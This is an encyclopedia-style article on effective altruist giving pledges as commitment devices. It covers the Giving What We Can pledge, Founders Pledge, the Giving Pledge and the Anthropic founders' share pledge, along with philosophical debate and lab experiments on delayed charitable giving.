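# The Giving What We Can pledge and other effective altruist giving pledges as commitment devices

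## What the pledges promise and what enforces them

Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Since 2009, people in the movement have publicly promised to give away part of what they earn or own. The best-known promise is the 10% Pledge, run by the charity Giving What We Can, in which people promise to give at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities until they retire. Through Founders Pledge, company founders promise to give away part of what they receive when they sell their shares. The Giving Pledge, made by billionaires, comes from outside the movement but is usually the one these pledges are compared with. In 2026, the founders of the AI company Anthropic made a promise larger than most of these put together.

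One reason to pledge to give, rather than just give, is that someone who signs at 22 may not trust themselves to give at 45, when they will have the money. A pledge used this way is a commitment device, an arrangement made now that makes it harder to act differently later or attaches a penalty to doing so. Giving What We Can applied the term to its own pledge in 2017. Founders Pledge's *Why join* makes the same case to prospective members, describing signing as "a way of holding your future self accountable to your values."

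Commitment devices differ in how hard they are to back out of. A soft one works through shame, reputation or self-image. For example, a smoker who tells her colleagues she has quit will be embarrassed if they catch her smoking. A hard one works through the law or by putting money out of reach. A saver who locks her wages in an account until December cannot spend them in June. Most giving pledges are softer than their solemn wording suggests, though a giver can harden one at any time by handing over the money early.

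### Giving What We Can

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, Oxford, decided in 2009 to commit a large part of his income to effective charities, influenced by ethicists such as Peter Singer. Friends and colleagues wanted to do something similar, so he and Will MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, set up Giving What We Can. By its own account, the organisation launched that November with 23 founding members, had 64 members within a year, and relied on volunteers until the summer of 2012. The founding members included Singer and the economist Michael Kremer.

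At first, people joined by signing a paper form and posting it. The organisation introduced online sign-up between April and June 2013, and at least one supporter worried that an easier, less ceremonial process would attract people who took the pledge less seriously. The organisation kept sending new members a physical form to preserve some feeling of solidity.

The pledge's wording also changed. In 2011 signers promised to fight poverty in developing countries and made the pledge "without regret". By mid-2014 they promised "sincerely", and more broadly, to help people in developing countries. Later that year Giving What We Can proposed removing the reference to the developing world so that members could give to whichever organisations they thought did the most good, including those working on animal welfare. Staff wanted a single concrete action for the whole movement, partly because they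 expected forthcoming books by Singer and MacAskill to bring in newcomers. One objector replied that nearly all morally serious people agree about desperate poverty, that the movement's other causes had far less agreement behind them, and that the change would put off people who did not fully accept effective altruism. The organisation adopted the new wording around the end of 2014.

The wider text has a clear advantage for a promise meant to last forty years, because people change their minds about causes. Under the old wording, a member who came to think factory farming was the worse problem would have had to resign or give against their own judgement. Members can now switch causes while still giving the amount they pledged.

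According to the same proposal, Giving What We Can once offered a "Give More Tomorrow" pledge for people who wanted to commit to giving after they got a pay rise or a first job. Staff thought the psychological literature favoured such future-dated promises, but the pledge did not catch on, and they concluded that it had mostly caused confusion.

By mid-November 2026, Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* counted 11,476 people from 122 countries who had promised to give 10% or more.

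### The wording of the 10% Pledge and the ways out of it

People who sign Giving What We Can's sign-up form, *Pledge to give*, first recognise that part of their income could do a significant amount of good and that they can live well enough on less. They then promise to give "at least 10% of what I earn" to "whichever organisations can most effectively ...", and to do so "for the rest of my life or until the day I retire". They can also pledge a percentage of their wealth, in which case they owe whichever amount is greater that year. According to Giving What We Can's *What is the Pledge?*, someone who signs before retirement has fulfilled the pledge once they retire, though many members plan to keep giving.

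The 10% refers to lifetime income. *5 things you've got wrong about the Giving What We Can Pledge* (Giving What We Can, 2024) lists the belief that members must give 10% every year as the first misconception. Annual giving is recommended, but a member can skip a year with heavy medical bills or a house deposit and catch up later. Some American members save up and make one large gift every two or three years because doing so has tax advantages in the US. A member who earns $50,000 a year for forty years owes $200,000 in total. If they skip three years, they fall $15,000 behind, which they could make up by giving 16% for the next five years.

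This is humane, but it also weakens the pledge as a commitment device. Members with a lifetime target can always tell themselves that they will catch up later, which is the kind of postponement the promise should guard against. With a yearly target, they would find out every December whether they had broken their word. Giving What We Can partly addresses this by advising members to withdraw if it thinks they will be unable to keep up the percentage "for a long period of time".

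Members also largely decide what counts as a gift. They may donate to any organisation, on or off Giving What We Can's platform, provided they have good reason to think it highly effective. Giving What We Can's *The 🔸10% Pledge* requires only that this belief be sincere. Students and people without an income give 1% of their spending money until they start to earn. Guidance from 2017 defined income as gross pay, with some leeway for people in countries that offer no tax deduction, and made no allowance for debt or a low nonprofit salary.

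The pledge has no legal force. Giving What We Can's sign-up form describes it as voluntary and "enforced solely by your own conscience." The organisation asks members to record their income and donations each year on an online dashboard, but describes this as optional (*How do you keep track of whether I follow through*). Members who would rather not report these figures can instead confirm whether they kept the pledge. In its strategy for the year, Giving What We Can (2026) reported that it could directly see the giving of only about 30% of its pledgers.

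Leaving is easy. A member fills in an online form, and, as staff explain in Giving What We Can's *How can I resign or unpledge for my pledge?*, the organisation ends the pledge and takes the name off the public list. The moral guidance is stricter than the procedure. Giving What We Can's *How permanent is a giving pledge?* compares the pledge to marriage, a promise made with firm intent and with life plans built around it, which drastic changes may still end. It accepts two grounds for withdrawing:

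- keeping the pledge would impose extreme costs, so that the member could not give and still keep a reasonable quality of life for themselves and their dependants;
- the member has found a way to do more good that rules out the donations, such as founding a nonprofit that will take all their money.

Convenience is not one of the two grounds for revoking the pledge, but a member can revoke it without showing that either ground applies, so these rules bind only people who already want to follow them.

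The remaining means of enforcement is reputation. Giving What We Can publishes members' names and encourages them to tell others about the pledge, partly because a long list of names helps make giving 10% normal. The list is flawed as a way to hold people to their word, because members who resign openly are removed from it, while those who quietly stop giving and never fill in the form can stay on. Members therefore gain reputation from having signed, and resigning openly damages it more than stopping silently. Friends, a spouse or colleagues who also pledged may well notice a lapse that the organisation cannot, and for many members the social pressure probably comes from them.

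Conscience can hold members to the pledge only if they understood it when they signed, and for some years Giving What We Can did not make sure they did. In *Our Mistakes*, the organisation admits to "mixed messages and unclear communication" about the pledge between 2014 and 2017. It had encouraged student groups to run pledge drives, and some people signed young without being urged to consider the long-term commitment. Some of its publicity presented the pledge as something to take quickly. It had also failed to make clear whether the pledge applied regardless of personal circumstances, or whether members could end it at all. Staff rewrote the website and campaign materials to stress a career-long commitment, added an explanation in 2017, and began steering people with uncertain finances towards a temporary pledge. Members from those years therefore signed the same pledge with different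 ideas of what it required, and some who later stopped may never have thought it bound them for life.

The temporary option, once called Try Giving, is now the Trial Pledge. A person chooses a share of income, at least 1%, and a period of between six months and five years. They can renew it, raise the percentage or move up to the 10% Pledge, and some people renew for their whole career because they never want to give as much as 10%. Giving What We Can also recommends it to anyone who believes a pledge must never be broken, since a short promise is easier to keep to the letter. In November 2026, 1,819 people were on a Trial Pledge and 5,694 had completed one. Under the stricter Further Pledge, a person sets a living allowance and gives away everything above it. When the 10% Pledge had 11,153 signers, the Further Pledge had 22.

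### Founders Pledge and donor-advised funds

Founders Pledge is designed for start-up founders, who often have little money but a large block of shares that nobody can yet value. It grew out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs, in 2015. Its members sign a legally binding promise, which makes it a harder commitment device than anything Giving What We Can offers, but they pay nothing when they sign. In *YC and Founders Pledge*, Altman (2016) recommended it to the companies in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. He wrote that it needed "only about 5 minutes of time" and that more than 500 founders had already signed.

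According to Founders Pledge's terms for joining and its *FAQ*, members owe a stated percentage of their personal proceeds to charity when a liquidity event, such as a sale of the company or a stock-market flotation, turns their shares into money. The minimum is now 5%, up from 2% in 2017, and the average is over 10%. Members can set a rising scale, such as 10% up to a certain sum and 50% beyond it. The pledge is void if the company fails or the founder never makes money from the shares. The money can go to any nonprofit in the world, including a foundation the member sets up, but gifts to political parties and candidates do not count.

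It is unclear whether the charity has ever enforced a pledge against someone unwilling to pay. In its FAQ, it calls the pledge "a personal commitment" and mentions neither a penalty for non-payment nor any case in which it pursued a member. It would have an obvious reason not to sue a founder, because it recruits founders through other founders. Even an unenforced contract may make founders more likely to pay, because a founder who has signed a legal document has to decide to break it, and a lawyer handling the sale of the company may well ask about it.

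As of April 2025, Founders Pledge's *Our story* listed more than $11.5 billion pledged and more than $1.5 billion donated. By the end of that year, donations had passed $2 billion and the organization had over 2,200 members, according to its *5 Moments of Progress We're Proud Of*. Much of the pledged sum depends on companies that haven't been sold yet, some of which will fail and leave nothing to donate, so the gap between the totals isn't evidence of broken promises. Measuring how many members kept their word would require a figure for what they owed after actual sales.

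Several universities run schemes with nearly the same name as the charity Founders Pledge. The one described in Columbia Business School's *What is the Founders’ Pledge?*, for example, raises money for Columbia, has no minimum and is not legally binding. It is not evidence of how well the charity's contract works.

Founders Pledge also offers its members a donor-advised fund, an account held by a charity, which matters for nearly every large promise discussed here. The donor pays in money or shares, usually takes the tax relief at once, and cannot get the gift back. The balance can stay invested until the donor recommends where it should go, and American law sets no annual minimum that such a fund must pay out. The fund binds donors to giving up the money about as tightly as a commitment device can, but it leaves the date and the recipient open. Paying in early would therefore protect a pledger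 who fears becoming less generous, but not one who fears dithering or coming to care about worse causes. Founders Pledge's own figures for 2025 show the lag on a small scale, with $359 million in contributions handled and $297 million in grants.

### The Giving Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett announced the Giving Pledge in June 2010. Signers promise to give at least half their wealth to philanthropy, in their lifetimes or in their wills, and each writes a public letter explaining why. Wikipedia's *The Giving Pledge* describes the pledge as "a public gesture of an intention to give, not a legal contract."

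Coacci (2025) reported in October that only one couple among the 256 signers had fulfilled the Giving Pledge: John Arnold, a former energy trader, and Laura Arnold, who had given away about $2 billion since signing in 2010. The count best fits living signers, who cannot yet have broken the promise because their wills can still fulfil it. This makes the pledge a very weak commitment device, because its only deadline is death, after which shame can no longer affect the person who promised.

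The fortunes of the Giving Pledge's original signers have grown faster than their giving. Fortune (2025), summarising a study by the Institute for Policy Studies, a critic of the pledge, reported that 32 of the 57 original American signers were still billionaires and that their combined wealth had risen by 283% since they signed. Eleven had dropped below a billion, mostly because of losses rather than gifts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted from the same study that the original signers who are still living billionaires would give another $370 billion if they fulfilled their pledges immediately.

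The study also found that about 80% of the original signers' estimated $206 billion in gifts had gone to private foundations. Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson for the pledge called the report "misleading" for leaving out gifts to foundations. The spokesperson has a point about commitment, since a billionaire who endows a foundation cannot take the money back for personal use. Critics fairly object that the money takes too long to reach working charities, but that is a separate issue from whether donors have bound themselves. Slow giving does not always come from weakening resolve. Buffett has donated more than $60 billion, yet Angelo (2026) quoted him telling shareholders that his early "grand philanthropic plans" had not proved feasible.

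### The Anthropic founders and their employees

Many founders and staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, have close ties to effective altruism, according to *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), an agency report in The New Indian Express. Its seven cofounders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, and Anthropic repeated it that October in its filing to go public.

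*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company describes the pledges in that filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Companies have to be careful about what they tell investors, so the wording may reflect legal caution more than any second thoughts among the founders. But it is accurate, because the pledges are not legally binding and any of the seven founders could change their mind without legal penalty. They also have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom.

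In *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) based the estimate on the founders' 1.69 billion shares and the last private price. Three weeks later, at the flotation price of $83 a share, the same 80% was worth about $112 billion. Each founder would keep an average of $16 billion of that by revoking the pledge. The founders have little reason, though, to hold on to their stock for the sake of control, which is a common motive. Under the planned structure, they together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share, and Sataua calculated that a founder could give away 98% of their stake and still take part in deciding how to cast those votes.

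Publicity on a scale no ordinary pledger faces holds the founders to their pledges, along with whatever they feel they owe to their own stated reasons. Nobody can soon test whether these are enough, because a lock-up bars the founders from selling or transferring their shares for up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, although some shares could be released after about 180 days.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a different arrangement, a donation programme in which the company gives three of its own shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cited an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw some $53 billion in matching shares at $95 a share. A match gives an employee a strong reason to go through with the gift, because a longer-serving employee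 who held back one share would deprive the charity of four if the matching shares were withheld too.

It is unclear how much of this is already irrevocable, because Canelakes does not separate the shares employees have moved into donor-advised funds, which they cannot take back, from the shares they have only promised, which they may be able to. Much of the stock has probably not moved yet, since many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until a lockup of up to 180 days ends in the spring of 2027, or somewhat earlier if the company's first-quarter results trigger an early release.

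## The arguments for and against binding a future self

Giving What We Can has argued for more than a decade that people should promise to give because they cannot rely on themselves to do it. Its *In Giving, It Pays to Precommit* (2012) begins with Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto their rocks. Donors similarly mean to give, but when the time comes they forget, put it off or spend the money on something else. Philosophers call this weakness of will, which means acting against what one still thinks best. Part of the explanation is hyperbolic discounting, the habit of weighing the present far more heavily than any later date, so that a donation that seemed reasonable a year ahead seems too large when it is due.

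The remedy is a commitment device, an idea the organisation takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Someone who pledges and then keeps the money breaks a promise as well as withholding a gift. Giving What We Can's *Want to increase the impact of your donations?* gives two more reasons to sign, community and culture. Members encourage one another and do not want to let each other down, and their example helps make generous giving normal. The argument from culture may be a good reason to pledge, but it is not an argument for binding a future self, since it applies even to donors who are certain they will keep giving.

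A pledge could keep a signer giving in several ways. Someone who has settled on 10% does not have to decide again every December. Signers who come to see themselves as people who give 10% will find it out of character to stop, and those who have told their friends will be embarrassed to. But a pledge can work even if the signer keeps it private. One member told nobody for a couple of years and still credits the promise with changing their life.

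Giving What We Can also suggested in 2012 that people procrastinate about reneging, as they do about everything else. That is true of a standing order, which runs until the donor cancels it. But a 10% pledger who has not automated the payments has to act in order to give, so procrastination makes them less likely to keep the pledge.

The organisation's evidence from outside charity has a similar weakness. It cited a programme in which smokers paid money into an account and lost it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. A third of those who joined quit, but only 11% of the smokers who received the offer took it up. Those who joined also stood to lose money, whereas a member who backs out of the pledge, by Giving What We Can's own account, risks disappointing a few people they barely know and looking weird.

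### Parfit's Russian nobleman

It is easy to approve of tying Odysseus to the mast because everyone agrees that getting loose would have been a mistake. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described a harder case. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

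Parfit compares this with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, however much he begs. The friend can refuse because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. When a person's judgement is sound, most people think he can always waive a promise made to him. A general may order his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order, but if he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. The middle-aged Russian is sane and sober and just disagrees with his younger self. His wife can keep her promise against his wishes only if she thinks she made it to a different person, the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her. Parfit thought she might plausibly see it that way.

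But this reasoning also undermines the young man's position. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, pointed out that if the older husband is a different self, the younger one signed away an inheritance that was not his. Parfit himself had given some weight to the objection that people can commit only their present selves. So a greater change in the husband gives his wife a better reason for refusing him but also weakens the young man's claim to dispose of the land.

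One reply is to deny that the two selves are separate agents. Christine Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, argues that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as the same agent over time, whatever the metaphysics of identity turns out to be. But she also criticizes the nobleman, who in her view fails to treat his future reasons as reasons at all and so goes to war with himself.

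The Prindle Institute (2022) compared Bill Gates to Parfit's nobleman, whose promise could be revoked only with his wife's consent, because Gates pledged in public partly to put pressure on his later self. Most pledges are less binding than the nobleman's. Members of Giving What We Can don't need a spouse's consent to end their pledge and can do so by filling in a form. Parfit also found it plausible that a commitment weakens as a person's psychological ties to their earlier self weaken. If so, a pledge signed at 22 has the least moral force for the 60-year-olds whose values have changed most, even though they are the people it was supposed to restrain.

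The younger self has a good claim to bind the older one when the older one still agrees with the pledge but fails to act on it. If the older self is thinking clearly and disagrees, there must be some reason to think the younger self was right, other than that it decided first.

### How much pressure a promise has to exert

The difference matters because the two cases need very different amounts of pressure. Suppose a gift costs a donor 100 and does good that she values at 120, and that she counts anything in the future at 70% of its value. A year ahead, both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so she compares 70 with 84 and plans to give. When payment is due, the cost is immediate but the benefit is still in the future, so she compares 100 with 84 and keeps the money.

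Now suppose she has promised to give, and the shame of breaking that promise would leave her 20 worse off. Giving would leave her only 16 worse off, so she gives, as she had wanted to all along.

Years later, the donor's values have changed, and the same gift, which costs 100, is worth only 60 to her. When payment falls due, she gives that value only 0.7 of its full weight, or 42, so only a penalty above 58 would compel her to pay. More generally, if she values the gift at *V*, the penalty has to exceed 100 − 0.7*V*. If she no longer cares about the gift at all, the penalty has to exceed its price.

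The shame also has to come promptly. If the donor expects to feel it only when she fills in a form next spring, she will discount it by the same factor of 0.7, from 20 to 14, which is not enough. The shame will probably also fall below 20 once her values change, because people who lose interest in effective giving have often lost touch with those whose opinion mattered to them. A soft pledge that overcomes weak will can therefore still fail to keep her giving after value drift.

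*Recommitting to Giving* describes a member who signed the pledge as a student in 2016, lost track of their giving over the years while still displaying the pledge badge online, and eventually admitted publicly that they had fallen short. They then started again, with simple systems to keep them on track. The soft pledge brought back someone who still believed in it, but they decided not to make up the donations they had missed.

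A pledge might also influence the values themselves and so keep *V* from falling in the first place. The member who first kept the promise private had signed at 21 and worried that it was unfair to bind a later self. If the two selves were one person, the later preferences deserved consideration, and if they were two people, the earlier one had no right to commit the other's income. The member pledged anyway, and came to describe this as self-determination because it helped choose which of several possible future selves would exist. Six years later, the member had no regrets. That is encouraging, but a person changed by the pledge is bound to approve of the change, and there is no way to know what the member would have thought without pledging.

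### Whether a breakable pledge is a pledge

In early 2017 effective altruists argued about what the pledge meant. The blogger Elizabeth, in *What is the Giving What We Can Pledge?* (2017), read Giving What We Can's FAQ and concluded that members were promising to give for as long as they felt like it. She saw no point in such a promise, since people who felt like giving would give anyway. She quoted an employee of 80,000 Hours, a related careers charity, who saw the pledge as a statement of ideals and did not want it to make him act against his better judgement. Others objected that this made it a statement of intent, and that nobody could rely on a promise whose maker would drop it when something better turned up.

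The employee argued that a pledge helps in the years when he would rather spend the money on himself, cannot be bothered to pick a charity, or forgets. It works like an agreement to meet a friend at the gym, which gets people out of the house without forcing them to exercise on a broken ankle. This is a sound defence of the pledge as a device against weak will, but his critics wanted protection against value drift, and he told them fairly openly that he did not.

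The official position was stricter than his. In *Clarifying the Giving What We Can pledge*, Julia Wise (2017) replied for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which then ran Giving What We Can, and called the pledge a commitment device. She had already told Elizabeth that wanting a new Xbox did not count as a serious unforeseen circumstance.

Elizabeth liked one reading of the pledge, as a guard against self-serving judgement. On this reading, it stops people from persuading themselves that buying takeaway dinners is good for the world, though they also go without the dinners when buying them really would be. Self-serving judgement differs from weak will because the donor acts on what they believe, and from value drift because they still want to help. Giving What We Can lets members withdraw when they find a way to do more good, and a member who wants the money will be tempted to believe they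 have found one.

Other people also rely on pledges. Giving What We Can uses its membership numbers to judge its own work and to persuade donors to fund it, so someone who signs casually misleads both the organization and its donors. One commenter concluded that people should make serious promises only when they are confident they would do the thing anyway or when the promise itself is very valuable. That is good advice for anyone who wants to be trusted, but if everyone signed only when confident of giving anyway, the pledge would bind only people who had little need of it.

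### The flat 10% and the fear of a ceiling

Giving 10% of a small income is a greater sacrifice per dollar than giving 10% of a large one. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that losing a tenth of it reduces everyone's well-being by the same amount. On that assumption, someone earning $30,000 and someone earning $300,000 make equal sacrifices, but the second gives ten times as much. A critic writing in 2016 guessed that the best rate was below 1% for many skilled but modestly paid effective altruists, and might be 90% or more for a typical billionaire. The critic also argued that a member of Congress earning $174,000 would do more good by voting 0.1% better than by giving away $17,400. One reader valued the better votes at nearer $40,000, which was too close to $17,400 to be sure which did more good, and doubted that saving a little effort would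 improve anyone's voting that much.

The critic also thought the pledge had outlived its purpose. It began as a promise about global poverty, where busy people could follow the recommendations of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The wording later widened to any cause, but the plan around it stayed much the same. The critic argued that donors who disagree about what "the most good" means, and who will be giving for decades, ought to do more of their own research. The best reply was the donor lottery, in which small donors pool their money and one randomly chosen winner researches where to give it all.

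Wise defended the flat rate as simple. A pledge that allowed for every circumstance would be fairer but as complicated as a tax code. The 10% rate was also only a minimum, and about a sixth of members reported giving more than that the previous year. In the discussion *Rethinking the 10% Giving Pledge*, one sympathetic commenter conceded that 10% is too much for some people and too little for others. That drawback may be acceptable in a commitment device, because a sliding scale with allowances for rent, debt and children would give a reluctant later self much more to argue about.

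The same simplicity may lower what some people give. One member who pledged 20% had at first wanted to give because it would help the world. After pledging, they thought they owed $25,000 because they had said so, and then that keeping their word mattered less than a comfortable retirement. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect, in which an outside reason for doing something displaces the wish to do it. The member also worried that someone who would have given 15% might pledge 10% and stop there. They regretted promising so much but intended to keep the promise. They still thought most people should usually take the 10% Pledge, since most effective altruists were giving less than that.

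Elizabeth worried that the 10% target would act as a ceiling, especially for high earners. A commenter who earned less hoped that meeting it each year would build a habit and make larger gifts easier later. A sixth of members gave more than 10%, but that does not settle the question, because nobody knows what members would have given without the target.

### Fixed terms

Some donors give a large share of their income but object to promising it for life. One holder of a Trial Pledge, the fixed-term version, argued that a pledge can work through advance decisions, identity and public accountability without being permanent, just as people train for marathons and finish degrees on limited commitments. The donor considered marriage a poor model because spouses build their lives around each other, whereas no single charity plans around one pledger. Each renewal also gives the pledger a chance to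 reconsider. The donor wanted Giving What We Can to stop presenting the shorter pledge as a step towards the lifetime one.

In its 2012 case for precommitment, Giving What We Can reported that gym members who renewed monthly were much more likely to go than those who had committed for a year. Keener people may have chosen monthly contracts, but the result still fits poorly with the idea that longer commitments make people more likely to follow through.

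By design, a fixed-term pledge does not guard against value drift, because a donor whose ideals have faded can let it expire with a clear conscience. It can still help with weak will if the donor renews it before the next payment is due, while the cost is distant. Dan Pandori wrote himself such a pledge to donate money he would otherwise save. It expires in 2030 unless he renews it, and it becomes void if he starts working at a nonprofit.

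Elizabeth proposed a lifelong pledge in which members would promise only to report their giving each year, not to give a set amount. The reporting was meant to help them much as keeping a food diary helps dieters eat better. Wise suggested that it might work better if people lost something when they failed to report. A commenter thought a pledge without an amount would persuade fewer outsiders, since people follow others who publicly commit to a sum.

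A lifelong pledge puts some people off signing and leaves others with a promise they no longer believe in, but a fixed-term pledge lets every donor stop giving when the term ends without breaking a promise.

### Savings, low-paid work and short AI timelines

People who leave good salaries to work directly on problems such as AI safety may need savings more than a pledge. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism gave this reason for their own reluctance to sign. Savings would let them retrain, start a project, or resign and speak freely if they discovered something wrong at work. A person who depends on their next pay cheque may avoid scrutinising their employer.

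Readers replied that many people can both donate and save. On a British salary of £50,000, take-home pay of about £37,000 could cover £22,000 of living costs, £5,000 of donations and £10,000 of savings. One reader warned that an imaginative enough donor can always think of a future emergency. Another suggested testing whether people truly need the cushion by looking at whether they are building it now or spending the money on taxis and restaurants. The pledge makes no allowance for a lower nonprofit salary, and Wise wrote in 2017 that some of the Centre's staff had decided not to sign.

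Expectations about AI have added an argument for giving sooner. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), a biologist and pledger writing as ScienceMon reasoned that if superintelligence arrives soon and goes badly, they will not be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will need the help much. One commenter replied that AI might instead replace most human labour and send investments soaring while billions of people without savings need assistance, in which case a donor who had saved could do more. Another commenter thought money would probably lose its usefulness and favoured giving faster.

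In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), Jeff Kaufman describes acting on a similar argument. He and his wife had given half their income since 2014, and in 2025 they drew on savings to give 81%. He reasoned that extra savings would improve their lives only if AI turned out not to matter much, which he thought increasingly unlikely. They could afford to be wrong because they would still have about $1 million after paying off their house. For donors who share his expectations, a promise about income in 2050 has little value, and the case for giving now largely replaces the case for binding a distant self.

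### Giving in advance

A donor who gives the money early needs no penalty, because the later self has nothing left to withhold. Tax rules, however, often reward waiting. Kaufman (2019), in *Long-term Donation Bunching?*, considered an American who earns $100,000 and gives $10,000 a year. Because the standard deduction was then about $12,000, those gifts would save no tax. If the donor gave nothing for five years and $60,000 in the sixth, $48,000 of it would be deductible. Kaufman advised against waiting, because people who wait may stop caring.

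The arithmetic supports his argument. If 13% of donors drop out each year, as he roughly estimated from a small sample, someone who gives $10,000 at the start of each of six years can expect to give about $44,000. Someone who saves the full $60,000 to give at the start of the sixth year can expect to give about $30,000, or $35,000 if they also donate the tax saving at a 22% tax rate. A donor with enough savings to give the full amount in the first year gives $60,000 for certain.

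One commenter objected that leaving the movement is not the same as raiding an account set aside for charity, and estimated their own risk of raiding one over two or three years at about 5%. At that rate, waiting a short time for the tax relief could make sense. Others suggested an enforceable contract to give, or an account that needs a second person's signature, which would give that person the role of the Russian's wife.

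Giving early also prevents donors from responding to what they learn later. In GiveWell's *Front-loading my personal giving this year* (2016), co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained why he was giving two years' donations at once. His reasons were possible tax changes and unusually good opportunities, not distrust of himself. If not for his personal circumstances, he would have preferred to give three years' worth, but no more, because too much could change.

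The most drastic suggestion, from a commenter, was to borrow against future income. A donor expecting to earn $200,000 a year for ten years would sell an investor a tenth of that income for about $100,000, give the money away at once, and pay the investor $20,000 a year. This would be far harder to escape than a pledge because the investor would have a financial incentive to collect. It would also let young people, who have the longest time in which to change their minds, give in advance, which they usually have too little money to do any other way. But the donor would pay $200,000 for the charity to receive half that amount.

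## Experiments on promising to give

The argument for binding a future self assumes that people who promise to give later want to give and would welcome being held to their promise. Economists have tested parts of that assumption in a laboratory and door to door, mostly with sums of a few dollars and delays of about a week. More people agree to give when the payment comes later, but many of the additional people don't want to give and prefer to be able to back out.

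### Agreeing now to pay next week

In *Time inconsistent charitable giving*, James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia (2021) asked students at the University of California, San Diego to give $5 to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in Africa. The students visited the laboratory twice, a week apart, and earned a fee each time. Of the 179 students whose $5 would come out of the first visit's fee, 31% agreed to give. Another 173 also decided at the first visit, but their $5 would come out of the second visit's fee, and they could not change their minds in between. Of these, 45% agreed.

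An earlier draft, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving* (2016), explains the gap without assuming that anyone is weak-willed. Suppose a student gets $2 worth of satisfaction from giving $5, so the gift leaves her $3 worse off. She also hates saying no to the person asking, and would pay $2.50 to avoid it. If the money is due today, she refuses, because losing $2.50 is better than losing $3. If it is due next week, and she counts next week's losses at 80% of their value, agreeing leaves her only $2.40 worse off in today's terms. Refusing would still leave her $2.50 worse off today, so she agrees.

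More generally, suppose giving leaves someone worse off by *L*, refusing leaves them worse off by *N*, and they multiply next week's losses by *d*. The delay changes their answer from no to yes when *L* is more than *N* but less than *N*/*d*. Everyone in that range loses by giving, unlike the weak-willed donor in the earlier example, who valued the gift above its cost but needed help to go through with it.

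If someone asks the student again a week later, before she has paid, she will refuse because the $3 loss is now immediate. She expects this, so she would rather be free to reconsider. The published version places more emphasis on reputation. A student who says yes immediately looks generous to the experimenter and to herself, but she doesn't pay until later.

To see who wanted to be bound by their first answer, the two economists asked 163 more students in the first week whether they would give $5 in the second, then asked them again when the second week came. A random draw settled which answer counted. In the first week, the students could set the chance that their first answer would count at 90%, 50% or 10%. About 23% of the students said yes and then no. Of that group, 65% had chosen 10%, which left them almost free to change their minds, and only 19% had chosen 90%.

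The students who did bind themselves were fairly reliable. Among those who first said yes, 14 of the 21 who chose 90% said yes again, as did 15 of the 21 who chose even odds, but only 12 of the 36 who chose 10%. So students who wanted a way out were less likely to say yes again, but those who wanted to be bound were no more likely to do so than those who didn't care. These groups are small, and the researchers warn that some students may have misunderstood the choice.

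Another 14% refused in advance but gave when the time came. About half of them had chosen 90%. They seem to have found giving tempting and tried to commit themselves to not giving, so a commitment device can also cost a charity money.

### Promises that people can take back

The 10% Pledge is easier to leave than any of these arrangements. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), in *The Pledging Puzzle*, tested a promise that was also easy to leave, with students at the same laboratory and again with $5. Students who pledged agreed to give the following week, with the words "Ask me again next week, and I will make my final decision." Some could only pledge or refuse, while others could also give immediately. The researchers sent some pledgers, chosen at random, a thank-you email the same day.

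| Choices offered | Pledged | Pledgers who backed out | Gave in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give now or refuse | – | – | 31% |
| Pledge or refuse, no thanks | 66% | 47% | 35% |
| Pledge or refuse, with thanks | 66% | 43% | 38% |
| Pledge, give now or refuse, no thanks | 48% | 71% | 35% |
| Pledge, give now or refuse, with thanks | 48% | 48% | 46% |

Without thanks, the pledge brought in hardly any more gifts than asking for the money on the spot, but it did sort students by how keen they were to give. When students could either give at once or pledge, the keenest 21% gave at once. The pledge then attracted mainly people who wanted neither to give nor to refuse, and 71% of pledgers backed out. The option to give at once had not made anyone less reliable. Of all the students who first said yes, whether by giving or pledging, 49% never gave, compared with 47% when pledging was the only way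 to say yes.

Whether such a promise works depends on how much people mind breaking it. The student in the earlier example would do best to say yes now and no next week, which is as bad for her as losing $2 today. But if breaking her word bothered her by more than 50 cents on top of the awkwardness of refusing, backing out would be worse for her than losing the $3, and she would give. A pledge should raise no more than an immediate request if people don't mind breaking it, and as much as a binding one if they mind a great deal. The 35% who gave after an unthanked pledge are much closer to the 31% than to the 45%, which suggests that most students minded very little about breaking a promise that only committed them to being asked again.

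Thanking people for pledging seems to have made it harder for them to back out. When students could also give immediately, 34 of the 71 pledgers who got a thank-you email backed out, compared with 17 of the 24 who did not get one. This difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and it would have been noticeably smaller if a couple of those 24 had answered differently. Those who got the email also reported feeling more pressure to donate. When pledging was the only way to say yes, the email made little difference.

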